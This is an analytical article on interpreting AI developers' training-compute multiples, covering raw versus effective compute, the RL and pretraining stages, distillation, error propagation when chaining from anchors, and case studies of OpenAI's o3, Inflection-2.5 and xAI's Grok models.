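The same difference may explain why OpenAI's losses show a sharp break in early 2026 while broader capability indices do not. METR has suggested that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, as reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss doesn't reflect this gain because it measures only how well a model predicts existing text. METR presents the idea as a hypothesis, and the note containing it had less review than METR's usual reports.

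### Wording that separates the two senses

If the developer says "effective", the multiple means effective compute. It usually does too if the developer says "equivalent" or compares the model with what an older method "would have needed". But a model that "used" or "trained on" ten times the compute probably consumed ten times as many operations or chip-hours, and a mention of chips or data centres nearby makes this more likely. Pandey's "100x", for example, was about construction, which better algorithms don't require.

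When the verb leaves it unclear whether a figure refers to raw or effective compute, the developer's argument can help. Inflection AI's "40% of the compute of GPT-4" must be raw, because claiming 40% of GPT-4's effective compute would have meant advertising a much worse model. OpenAI's sentence about o3 applies one "order of magnitude" to both training compute and reasoning at the time of use. Reasoning at the time of use is an amount of work the model does, so the training figure is probably raw as well.

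Efficiency claims, such as Magic's, give f but not the raw compute, so readers can't calculate effective compute from them alone.

When the wording is unclear, the developer's hardware can sometimes indicate whether the multiple means raw or effective compute. Suppose a developer trained a model on its whole cluster for three months, and six months later announces a successor with "10x the compute". Using ten times the raw compute would have taken 30 months on the same chips, at the same utilisation and in the same number format. Unless the developer has acquired a lot of new hardware, most of the "10x" must come from efficiency gains.

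## Which stages of training does the multiple cover?

A developer who reports a tenfold increase may have increased only one stage of training. Let P be the number of operations in the older model's pretraining and R the number in its RL. If the new model has the same amount of pretraining and m times as much RL, then

growth in total compute = (P + mR) / (P + R)

The answer depends mostly on how large RL was, relative to pretraining, before the increase.

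| Older model's RL as a share of its pretraining | Total growth with 10x RL | Total growth with 20x RL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| 1% | 1.09 | 1.19 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 100% | 5.5 | 10.5 |
| 1,000% | 9.2 | 18.3 |

If pretraining compute also grows, P in the numerator must be multiplied by its own growth factor. If the predecessor's RL used 10% as much compute as its pretraining, a developer who doubles pretraining compute and uses ten times the RL compute raises the total by a factor of (2 + 1) / 1.1 ≈ 2.7.

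A developer who scales up RL compute tenfold with each model and leaves pretraining unchanged moves down one row of the table each time. The first steps barely increase total training compute, while the later ones increase it almost tenfold. This is why Epoch AI expected the early pace of RL growth to be short-lived. In 2025 it calculated that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would reach the scale of the largest training runs within about a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, or about fourfold a year.

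### From o1 to o3

OpenAI's claim about o3 is the best-known multiple that seems to cover only one stage of training. In the sentence that claims an "additional order of magnitude", OpenAI first says that it retraced its earlier scaling path, "this time in RL". This suggests that the multiple refers to RL compute, though it could refer to total compute.

A chart in the launch livestream is stronger evidence. It plots scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, against training compute for successive versions of o1 and o3. The chart shows the final o3 at ten times the compute of the final o1. The presenters didn't explain what the compute axis measured. Epoch AI argues that it must be RL compute, because the earliest o1 on the chart has about 10,000 times less compute than o3 and still scores around 25%.

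Suppose the axis showed total compute and o3 had used 10^26 operations. The earliest o1 would then have used 10^22, about as much as ImageGPT, OpenAI's early image model. A language model trained on so little compute would be very bad at competition mathematics. OpenAI would also have had to train a series of o1 versions that stopped at different points in pretraining, which makes no sense as a way to develop a reasoning model. If the axis shows RL compute instead, the early points come from a fully pretrained model that has only just started RL.

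The timing also fits this reading. OpenAI released o3 four months after o1, and total training compute grows only about 1.6-fold in four months at the field's average rate.

OpenAI's published pretraining losses are further evidence. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary of Kaplan's article, lists GPT-4o and o1 at about 0.904 and o3 at about 0.902. If OpenAI had done ten times as much pretraining for o3 with the same methods, the loss should have fallen much further. With an illustrative scaling exponent of 0.1, it would have fallen to 0.72 if the lowest achievable loss is zero, or to 0.82 if it is 0.5. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, while their scores on a general capability index rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

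o3 almost certainly used about ten times the RL compute of o1, on top of similar pretraining. Its total compute grew by a smaller factor, which depends on how much RL compute o1 used.

### How much RL was there to multiply?

OpenAI has never published o1's RL compute, so Epoch AI looked for comparable models whose developers had disclosed more. The closest was DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model with test scores similar to o1's. Ege Erdil, writing for Epoch AI, had estimated that R1's RL took about 6 × 10^23 operations and generated about 2 trillion tokens. That compute is about 20% of the amount used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek built R1 from.

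The 20% can be checked against the token counts, because R1 and V3 are the same size. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Generating a token and learning from it in RL takes about 8 operations per parameter, compared with 6 for a token of pretraining. With 2 trillion RL tokens, the ratio is (2 × 8) / (14.8 × 6), or about 18%.

However, the 2 trillion tokens were an estimate, and DeepSeek's hardware figures suggest that it was much too high. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives about 198 hours on 512 H800 chips for R1-Zero, a preliminary model that learned to reason through RL, and about 80 hours on the same chips for R1 itself. Preparing fine-tuning data took another 5,000 chip-hours. The total is about 147,000 chip-hours, or 5.5% of what V3's pretraining took.

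At their full 16-bit speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second each, the chips could have performed 5.2 × 10^23 operations in that time, which is less than Erdil's estimate. Real RL runs also operate far below full speed. At 5–20% utilisation, the total would be between 2.6 × 10^22 and 1.0 × 10^23 operations, or roughly 1–3.5% of V3's pretraining instead of 20%. If the chips did part of the work in FP8, these figures could be up to about 50% higher.

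Epoch AI's other two examples had even smaller RL stages relative to their pretraining. Nvidia developed Llama-Nemotron Ultra from Llama 3.1-405B, and Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 × 10^23 operations for its RL is about 0.4% of the original model's training. For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, Epoch AI worked from the number of attempts. Training ran for 90 steps, each with 64 problems and 8 attempts per problem. If an attempt averaged 10,000 tokens, a length that Epoch AI read off a graph, the model generated about 460 million tokens. It has 14 billion parameters, so

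RL compute ≈ 6 × 14 billion × 460 million ≈ 4 × 10^19 operations

This is less than 0.01% of the compute used to pretrain the model. The factor of 6 doesn't include the compute used to generate the answers, which would add only a third.

These two models are poor guides to o1, though. Before RL, their developers fine-tuned them on worked solutions written by other reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1 in Nvidia's case and OpenAI's o3-mini in Microsoft's. The two models had therefore already learned much of what o1 presumably had to discover through RL.

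The last clue was a January 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that RL spending was still small at every company and that "Spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains". He expected companies to scale it up to hundreds of millions of dollars and beyond. At DeepSeek-V3's cost of about $6 million for 3 × 10^24 operations, $1 million would pay for 5 × 10^23, though fewer in RL, where utilisation is lower. Epoch AI could not tell whether Amodei had particular models in mind or was only illustrating the scale, and he would have been guessing about other companies' models.

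Epoch AI concluded that o1's RL, and most likely o3's, used less compute than the largest training runs, which then exceeded 10^26 operations. It also thought the gap was probably not many orders of magnitude, because it put both R1 and Llama-Nemotron Ultra above 10^23. That lower bound now looks weak, since DeepSeek's chip-hours put R1 at or below 10^23, and Llama-Nemotron Ultra would also fall below it at the utilisation typical of RL. The comparison with o1 is rough in any case, because o1 is probably larger than R1, which would make each token take more compute, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how efficiently o1 was trained.

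Even a wide range is useful here, because the formula's result varies little across it when RL is a small share of the compute. Suppose that o1 and o3 each used 3.8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining, Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o.

| Assumed RL compute of o1 | RL compute of o3 | Total for o3 | Growth from o1 to o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^25 | 1.02 |
| 6 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^24 | 4.4 × 10^25 | 1.14 |
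| 6 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^25 | 9.8 × 10^25 | 2.2 |

The assumptions about o1's RL differ by a factor of 60, but the totals for o3 differ by a factor of only 2.5. A reader who applied OpenAI's "order of magnitude" to all of training would estimate about 3.8 × 10^26 operations for o3, roughly four times the highest total in the table.

### What ten times the RL buys

Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses OpenAI's charts to compare the returns on RL with those on letting a model reason longer when it answers. When OpenAI launched o1, it published two graphs of AIME scores, one against training compute and one against compute per answer. The compute axes had no numbers but were logarithmic, so Ord could measure that each covered a factor of about 100. A later version of the graphs with relative numbers on the axes confirmed this.

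Over that hundredfold range, more reasoning per answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while more RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL trend continues in the chart from the o3 launch, where the score rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold. RL compute therefore has to grow by about twice as many orders of magnitude as reasoning time for the same gain, so ten times the RL raises the score about as much as three times the reasoning (the square root of 10 is 3.2). Ord checked this against a separate OpenAI chart and found that o3 matched o1's performance using about a third as many tokens.

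In Ord's example, scaling up RL raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining figure. This one-off increase of about 9% has the same benefit as tripling the compute used for every answer, which made it an excellent trade for OpenAI.

RL compares much less favorably with pretraining. Ord cites two older estimates that a hundredfold increase in training is worth about a thousandfold increase in compute per answer. If RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as compute per answer for the same gain, matching a hundred times the pretraining would take a million times the RL. By the same arithmetic, "10x" in RL is worth only about 2.2x in pretraining. This conversion is rough, partly because one of the two estimates comes from research on board games, but it suggests that multiples for different stages aren't directly comparable.

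Ord's evidence has some limits. OpenAI has published RL curves only for AIME, and gaining a percentage point isn't equally hard at every score. The comparison of o1 with o3 also attributes the whole improvement to RL compute, though OpenAI may have used better problems or methods too. The stages also interact. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that when Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, trained its Composer 2 model, a lower pretraining loss led to better results from RL. The same "10x" in RL could therefore be worth more on a better base model.

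The risk of crediting everything to compute is greater when analysts infer the increase in compute from benchmark results. Ord found that o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to match it on two benchmarks, and noted that this would fit another tenfold increase in RL. It would also fit a smaller increase combined with better methods, and OpenAI has not stated a multiple for the step from o3 to GPT-5.

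### RL multiples since o3

By late 2025, Ord thought that RL had grown about a millionfold while at most doubling the cost of training. He doubted that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic had yet spent as much compute on RL as on pretraining, though xAI had presented Grok 4 as having reached that point. In 2026, Reflection's Beam used more chip-hours for RL than for pretraining, and its RL may have taken 0.9 to 3.4 times as many operations as its pretraining. A successor to Beam with the same pretraining and ten times the RL would use 5 to 8 times the total compute. For o3, the corresponding multiple of total compute was probably between 1 and 2.

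RL on this scale is also becoming too expensive for many researchers to study. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) compares access to full-scale post-training with access to pretraining at the start of 2023, when the resources pretraining required were already putting it out of reach. As fewer groups can afford to run and document large RL stages, outsiders will have fewer models like R1 to compare with those whose training details are secret.

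Cursor, a much smaller company than OpenAI, has claimed a larger multiple. When it announced a partnership with SpaceX, it wrote that Composer 1.5 "scaled reinforcement learning by over 20x", apparently relative to the first Composer. Unlike OpenAI, Cursor specified the stage of training, but it didn't specify the unit. A reference to "each step up in compute" two sentences later suggests that it meant compute rather than, for example, the number of practice tasks.

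Total compute may still have grown by much less than a factor of 20. If the first Composer's RL used 5% as much compute as its pretraining (a made-up figure), a twentyfold increase would have made RL as large as pretraining, and total compute would have grown by a factor of 1.9.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the company used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2. Synthetic tasks are exercises that a program or model creates, such as rebuilding a feature that has been deleted from a working codebase. A model can attempt each task once or a hundred times, and an attempt can be short or run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so the number of tasks gives little indication of how much compute the training used.

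### What belongs to the RL stage

Even "RL compute" needs a definition. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) separately counts the compute used to generate attempts, score them and update the model, and points out that two methods can use the same total in very different ways. For instance, if a second model scores the attempts, running that model uses part of the total.

RL usually takes 8 operations per parameter for each token. This can rise to 10, according to *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), because some methods also run a frozen reference copy of the model to keep the new one from drifting too far from it. Ordinary training takes 6, so one token of RL counts as 1.33 or 1.67 tokens of ordinary training.

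A developer can leave out the compute used for generating answers or for updating the model without changing the multiple, as long as it trained both models the same way. If the training method changed, the multiple depends on what the developer counts. Suppose the older model learned from every answer it generated, while the newer one generated ten times as many tokens but learned only from the most useful quarter. Per parameter, generating a token takes 2 operations and learning from it takes 6. The older model therefore used 2 + 6 = 8 operations for each token it generated, and the newer one used 2 + (6 × 0.25) = 3.5. The developer could report that RL grew 10 times (tokens generated), 4.4 times (all operations) or 2.5 times (operations used for updates).

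Some training also falls between pretraining and RL. Developers often continue ordinary next-token training on selected material, a phase called mid-training, or teach the model to handle longer documents. Teaching DeepSeek-V3 to handle longer documents took 119,000 chip-hours, compared with 5,000 for everything DeepSeek called post-training. A developer who counted this phase as post-training would report a post-training figure about 25 times as high.

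### Experiments and abandoned runs

A multiple usually compares final training runs, which took less than half of the research and development compute budget at each of the three companies that Denain and Wu studied.

| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
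| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, tests of ideas for possible use in final runs, and models the companies never released. The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai come from documents they published when they went public, while OpenAI's is an earlier Epoch AI estimate. The costs of the final runs are all estimates. About 40% of MiniMax's final-run cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers the final runs' share of MiniMax's total to about 12%.

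These are shares of spending. Chips used for research spend more time idle, between experiments or after failed jobs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

The share can also change from one model to the next. If a company's final run goes from 10% to 20% of its R&D compute, and the run grows tenfold, its R&D compute has grown only fivefold. RL may require particularly heavy experimentation, because developers have to find out which problems and scoring methods work. DeepSeek, for example, tried out its methods on a 30-billion-parameter model before training R1, and the 147,000 chip-hours don't include those experiments.

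### Synthetic data and distillation

When one model writes training material for another, it is unclear whose compute the writing belongs to. Suppose a developer has Llama 3.1-405B write a trillion tokens, and then trains a 14-billion-parameter model on them. The operations for the two jobs are:

writing = 2 × 405 billion × 1 trillion = 8.1 × 10^23 operations

training = 6 × 14 billion × 1 trillion = 8.4 × 10^22 operations

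Generating the training data takes almost ten times as much compute as training on it. The developer could honestly report either the compute for training alone or the total. If its earlier model also had 14 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens of human-written text, it could defensibly say that the new model used "the same compute" or "eleven times the compute".

Distillation trains a model to imitate the outputs of a more capable one, called the teacher. A compute multiple can leave out both the compute used to generate those outputs and the compute used to train the teacher, which may be far larger. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* explains that V3 learned its reasoning from the R1 series, which is partly why V3's 5,000 chip-hours of post-training look so small. If V3's teacher needed about as many chip-hours as the R1 work that DeepSeek documented, including them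 would raise V3's post-training total about 30-fold.

Adding the teacher's training to every student's total would count the same work many times, so leaving it out is a sensible convention. But it means a model's capabilities can grow much faster than its reported compute, especially when the teacher belongs to another company. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's accusation that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. None of Claude's training would appear in a compute figure for MiniMax's models.

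### Continuing from an older model

A developer can save compute by continuing to pretrain an existing model instead of starting again. If the older model took 4 units of compute and the developer adds 2 more, the new model's total is 1.5 times the older model's, but the added training used only half as much compute as the older model. A statement about "this training run" could refer to either figure.

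The largest developers may regularly continue pretraining older models. Replying to backslashN on LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov inferred from the published loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic are both probably doing this. He guessed, for example, that Claude Fable 5.2 is Fable 5.0 with more training. Neither company has confirmed this. If Nesov is right, successive models in a series share most of their compute, so the multiple between them is close to 1 even when the later model is much newer and better.

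The multiple is harder to interpret when the older model was built on another company's model. Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 both started from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese developer Moonshot, to which Cursor added more pretraining and a large RL stage. Cursor is now training a larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, "using 10x more total compute". The word "total" indicates that the figure covers every stage, but not whether the baseline includes Moonshot's compute. Including it would double the estimate for the new model if, hypothetically, Moonshot supplied half of the compute behind Composer 2.5, and would raise the estimate tenfold if Moonshot supplied nine-tenths.

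## How do analysts turn a multiple into a number of operations?

If an older model took 2 × 10^25 operations and its developer says the new one used ten times the compute, the new one took 2 × 10^26. This is chaining: an analyst starts from an anchor and multiplies by what developers have said about later models. The arithmetic is trivial. Most of the work lies in making sure the two numbers belong together, and it goes roughly in this order:

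1. Fix the baseline, the exact model that the claim compares the new one with.
2. Choose an anchor. If the baseline's compute is known, the baseline is the anchor. If not, the analyst needs a second statement that ties the baseline to a better-known model, which adds a link to the chain (as happens with Grok 4).
3. Decide which unit and which stage of training the multiple refers to, and put the anchor in the same terms. A multiple of pretraining should multiply only the anchor's pretraining, for instance, whereas the figures in Epoch AI's database are meant as totals.
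4. Multiply.
5. Check the result against the chips and time the developer had.

Analysts can use the last step to catch a misreading. Suppose someone took Pandey's "100x gpt-4 compute" to mean a single training run, which would need 2.1 × 10^27 operations. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, calculate that 100,000 H100s running in FP8 at 35% utilisation perform about 6 × 10^26 operations in 100 days. The run would therefore take that cluster almost a year, which fits Pandey's point that new data centres had to be built first.

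### The main anchors

Epoch AI's database has a training compute figure for 1,429 of its 3,731 models, according to *Records*. Far fewer are large enough to serve as anchors for today's leading models. The table shows some models from Epoch AI's list of those trained with more than 10^25 operations, with the list's label for each estimate.

| Model | Operations | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
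| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Published parameters and data | High-precision |
| Inflection-2 | 1.0 × 10^25 | Total announced by the developer | High-precision |
| Grok 2 | 3.0 × 10^25 | Training time, available hardware, company statements | High-precision |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Reported chips and training time | Low-precision |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 | Hardware details and test scores | Low-precision |
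| Mistral Large | 1.1 × 10^25 | Training cost and a cloud provider's prices | Low-precision |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | "A few tens of millions of dollars" | Low-precision |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | Test scores | Low-precision |

Llama 3.1-405B and GPT-4o have the same number of operations, but the Llama figure is a much more reliable anchor. Anyone can recalculate it from what Meta published and use it to check a multiple that Meta stated. The GPT-4o figure comes from the test-score method, whose errors can reach a factor of five.

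Costs are also an unreliable basis for estimating compute. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that estimates based on cloud rental prices were, on average, about twice as high as estimates based on the cost of owning the hardware. An analyst who doesn't know which kind of cost an executive meant could be off by about a factor of two for that reason alone.

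The list of large models doesn't define how wide "high-precision" and "low-precision" are, but Epoch AI's database uses different labels with defined widths. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" within a factor of 10 and "speculative" within a factor of 31. These are 90% intervals, so the true value will fall outside the range for one estimate in ten, even if Epoch AI judges its uncertainty perfectly. Each label describes whichever of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size is least certain, which is usually the compute.

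Llama 2-70B shows how good a "confident" estimate can be. Meta reported the chip-hours as well as the size of the model and its training data, so Epoch AI could use both standard methods. The estimate from chip-hours is 7.7 × 10^23 operations and the estimate from model and data size is 8.4 × 10^23, a difference of 9%.

### How well is GPT-4's compute known?

GPT-4 is the most important reference point because so many people have compared other models with it. OpenAI's technical report withheld details about "hardware, training compute, dataset construction" and more, as quoted in *GPT 4*, a reference page on the model. Much of what outsiders believe about GPT-4's training comes from Patel and Wong (2023), whose SemiAnalysis article *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* published details they had gathered "from many sources".

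A year later, Patel and Nishball put the total at about 2.15 × 10^25 operations, on roughly 20,000 A100s over 90 to 100 days. That implies utilisation of about 42%. The leaked data that Transformer described had 25,000 A100s running for the same period, which would need only 34% utilisation to reach the same total. Both figures are plausible.

The assumption that GPT-4 was trained on A100s is fairly safe. Cottier and colleagues note that it finished training in August 2022, and they date the release of the next chip, the H100, to September of that year. If OpenAI used 20,000 to 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days at 30–50% utilisation, the total was between 1.5 and 3.4 × 10^25 operations. The usual estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 is within a factor of 1.6 of both ends. Epoch AI labels the estimate "speculative", which allows for a much larger error, presumably because the leaks themselves could be wrong.

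GPT-3's compute provides another check on the estimate for GPT-4. Patel and Wong wrote that OpenAI wanted to scale up 100-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Cottier and colleagues' figures imply that GPT-3's main training run took about 3.2 × 10^23 operations, so the goal would have been about 3.2 × 10^25, roughly 50% above the usual estimate. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the 100-fold figure was a goal, not a measurement, and it comes from the same firm as the hardware figures.

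### Inflection-2.5

The start-up Inflection AI made a claim that shows how chaining can go wrong even when the wording is clear. Inflection AI's *Inflection-2.5* (2024) announces a model that approached GPT-4's performance but "used only 40% of the amount of compute for training". Further down, the post speaks of "training FLOPs", so the unit is raw operations. The baseline is GPT-4, which is also the anchor:

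0.4 × 2.1 × 10^25 = 8.4 × 10^24 operations

But less than four months earlier, Inflection AI's *Inflection-2* (2023) had given that model's training compute as "~10²⁵ FLOPs". Taken at face value, the chain implies that the company made a better model with 16% less compute than the one before. Epoch AI therefore raised its estimate for the newer model to 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOPs.

Inflection AI had enough hardware for either estimate, so the hardware can't show which is right. The company trained Inflection-2 on 5,000 H100s in FP8. At Patel and Nishball's 35% utilisation, those chips would need 33 days for 10^25 operations and 28 days for 8.4 × 10^24. They could have performed about 3.2 × 10^25 operations in the 106 days between the two announcements. The company was also looking forward to using a cluster of 22,000.

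Epoch AI's correction is reasonable, but the evidence doesn't require it. The conflict disappears if GPT-4 used 2.5 × 10^25 operations, which is well within the range above, or if Inflection AI rounded a somewhat smaller number up to 10^25. A better model can also use less compute than its predecessor. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI did this by putting more post-training into a smaller model. That option was less attractive in early 2024, when RL training still used little compute, but better data or methods could have had the same effect.

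A 19% difference between two estimates, too small to matter for most purposes, decided whether Inflection-2.5 belonged on Epoch AI's list, because the list starts at 10^25 operations. The extra duties in the EU's AI Act start at the same threshold, and an estimate this close to it can't establish which side a model is on.

A deeper problem with the claim is that Inflection AI was talking about another company's model. Willison (2024), linking to the announcement on his blog, remarked that he hadn't known GPT-4's training compute was public. It wasn't, and the announcement gives no source for it. Inflection AI knew its own compute and presumably divided it by a guess at GPT-4's.

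To undo that division, an analyst needs Inflection AI's guess of GPT-4's compute, even if it was wrong. If the company believed that GPT-4 had used 3 × 10^25 operations, then Inflection-2.5 used 1.2 × 10^25, even if GPT-4 really used half or twice as many as the company believed. Inflection AI had an incentive to guess high, since a larger figure for GPT-4 made its own model look more efficient. And if it took its guess from the same leaks as everyone else, its "40%" provides no independent evidence about GPT-4.

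The same post says that Inflection-1, the company's first model, used about 4% of GPT-4's training compute, compared with about 40% for Inflection-2.5. If both percentages rest on the same guess about GPT-4's compute, any error in that guess cancels out, and Inflection-2.5 used about ten times the compute of Inflection-1.

### How errors combine

Errors in compute estimates are best treated as factors, since an estimate is about as likely to be half the true value as twice it. If the errors in a chain are independent, some will partly cancel. Suppose an anchor is uncertain by a factor a and a multiple by a factor b. With errors that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale,

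combined factor = exp(√((ln a)² + (ln b)²))

Each further link adds another squared logarithm under the square root. The table starts with an anchor uncertain by a factor of 2, which is reasonable for GPT-4 if the leaks are accurate. Each multiple it adds is uncertain by a factor of 1.5, so a stated "10x" could be from about 7 to 15.

| Chain | Independent errors | All errors in the same direction |
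|---|---|---|
| Anchor alone | 2 | 2 |
| Anchor and one multiple | 2.2 | 3 |
| Anchor and two multiples | 2.5 | 4.5 |

A claim of "10x GPT-4" would give 2.1 × 10^26 operations, with a range from 9.4 × 10^25 to 4.7 × 10^26. If the factors of 2 and 1.5 represent 90% intervals, this range is also a 90% interval.

Cottier and colleagues combined errors in a similar way to estimate the cost of training runs. They drew thousands of possible values for each input and calculated the cost for each set of values. Their two most important inputs were the price of a chip, known within a factor of 2 for GPUs, and the number of chip-hours, known within a factor of 3. The formula combines these into a factor of 3.7. Their full simulation, which includes several smaller uncertainties, gave costs between 0.3 and 4 times the central estimate.

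Because the formula squares the logarithms, the largest error accounts for most of the total uncertainty. If a developer replaced "10x" with an exact ratio, the uncertainty of a one-link chain from GPT-4 would fall only from a factor of 2.2 to a factor of 2. With a "likely" anchor, which is accurate to within a factor of 10, the vague multiple raises the uncertainty only to a factor of 10.4. Analysts can therefore usually improve an estimate more by finding a better anchor than by finding a more exact multiple.

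### Why the real risk is larger

The formula works only if the analyst has understood the claim. If the multiple might refer to RL alone or to all of training, it gives two separate estimates, which a single number with a wider error range represents poorly. OpenAI's "order of magnitude" for o3 gives a total of 3.9 to 9.8 × 10^25 operations if it refers to RL, and 3.8 × 10^26 if it refers to all of training. A compromise of around 1.5 × 10^26 would not be the best estimate under either reading. It is better to keep both estimates and look for evidence that rules one out, as the chart from o3's launch very nearly does. The same applies when the multiple might refer to raw or effective compute, because the two answers can easily differ by more than any plausible rounding error.

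The errors may not be independent, either. A company that tends to round up will probably do so each time, which moves a two-link chain towards the 4.5 in the table. This makes Grok 2 a risky starting point, because xAI is a source for both the anchor and the multiples.

Errors in an anchor also affect every estimate that starts from it. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculates that a Microsoft data centre in Atlanta could do 23 such runs each month. If GPT-4 took 3 × 10^25 operations, the number falls to 16, and every compute estimate based on a multiple of GPT-4 rises by 43%. Because these estimates are all wrong by the same factor, averaging them doesn't remove the error, and close agreement among them doesn't show that they are accurate.

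Estimates from test scores have a similar weakness. Epoch AI used one set of curves, fitted to models of known compute, to estimate the compute of GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several others from their scores. As methods improve, newer models reach a given score with less compute, so the curves increasingly overestimate their compute. Epoch AI declined to apply the method to Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason.

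### When to give a range or a bound instead

A single number stops being useful when the remaining readings of a claim give estimates that differ by more than the anchor's error, or when the anchor is so uncertain that the new model might have used less compute than the central estimate for the old one. A "10x" claim applied to a "likely" anchor is a borderline example of the second case, because its 90% interval runs from roughly the old model's central estimate to a hundred times as much.

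A range then shows the uncertainty better than a single figure, and Epoch AI gives one for some models. It inferred from Anthropic's remark about the cost of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that the model used between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 operations. The 3.4 × 10^25 in its list is close to the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, and anyone who applies a multiple to it should apply the multiple to both ends of the ninefold range as well. Epoch AI considered 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 operations probable for Claude Opus 4 but listed 1.5 × 10^26, which someone who sees only the list could mistake for a measurement.

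Sometimes analysts don't have enough evidence to give even a range. For o1, o3 and GPT-4.1, Epoch AI says only that training probably took more than 10^25 operations, based on the models' abilities and the hardware OpenAI had. A lower bound like this is enough to tell whether a model exceeds the EU's threshold, but it can't be used to measure growth from one model to the next.

If multiplying the anchor by the multiple gives more operations than the developer's chips could have performed in the time available, the analyst should discard the result and report the hardware limit as an upper bound. Lowering the estimate until it fits would hide an error in the anchor, the multiple or the interpretation of the claim.

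## What do xAI's claims about Grok 2, 3 and 4 add up to?

Elon Musk has claimed a tenfold increase in training compute from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and another from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Multiplying Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 2 by both increases gives 3 × 10^27 operations for Grok 4, about six times Epoch AI's estimate for that model. The claim about Grok 3 is roughly right, though it could be off by half. The tenfold increase for Grok 4 was in reinforcement learning alone, but Musk multiplied it by the earlier increase as if it covered all of training.

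### Grok 2

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 2's training took 3.0 × 10^25 operations and labels the estimate "high-precision". It is consistent with a statement by Musk, which Vladimir Nesov pointed out on LessWrong. Around Grok 3's launch in February 2025, Musk said that Grok 2 had trained on fewer than 8,000 GPUs. If they were H100s running in BF16 at 40% utilisation, 8,000 of them would need 109 days for 3.0 × 10^25 operations, slightly longer than GPT-4's training reportedly took.

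xAI also showed a plot on which Grok 2 used slightly more compute than GPT-4. That fits too, since the usual estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10^25. But xAI presumably had to guess where to put GPT-4, like everyone else outside OpenAI, so the plot is weak evidence. Like much of the evidence behind Epoch AI's estimate, both clues come from xAI itself.

### Grok 3: ten times or fifteen?

Musk claimed in a post that Grok 3's pretraining used "10X more compute than Grok 2". SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI unveils Grok-3 with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2025) reports that xAI's researchers gave a range of 10 to 15 times at the launch. Multiplying Grok 2's compute by 10 and by 15 gives 3.0 × 10^26 and 4.5 × 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3 is 4.6 × 10^26, very close to the higher figure, though Epoch AI doesn't say that it reached its estimate by multiplying Grok 2's compute.

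Nesov suggested that the two numbers measured different things. A member of xAI's team gave the 10x, while Musk gave the 15x when he was also talking about how few GPUs Grok 2 had used. Musk may have been comparing numbers of chips. Grok 3 trained on 100,000 H100s, and a fifteenth of that is about 6,700, which fits "fewer than 8,000". Both claims could then be true, since fifteen times as many chips running for two-thirds as long at the same utilisation perform ten times the operations.

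R&D World used the same two numbers to compare supercomputers. It reported that Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, was said to be ten times as powerful as the company's previous system, and that Musk put the real value closer to 15. This supports Nesov's reading a little, but the reporter could also have been interpreting the same loose remarks.

*Grok 3 Beta* (2025), xAI's own announcement, uses yet another baseline. It says that the model trained with "10x the compute of previous state-of-the-art models" but doesn't say which models. The post compares Grok 3's test scores with those of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3, and xAI would have had to guess the compute for most of these. Ten times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o is 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, while ten times DeepSeek-V3's compute is only 3 × 10^25 FLOP, no more than Grok 2 used.

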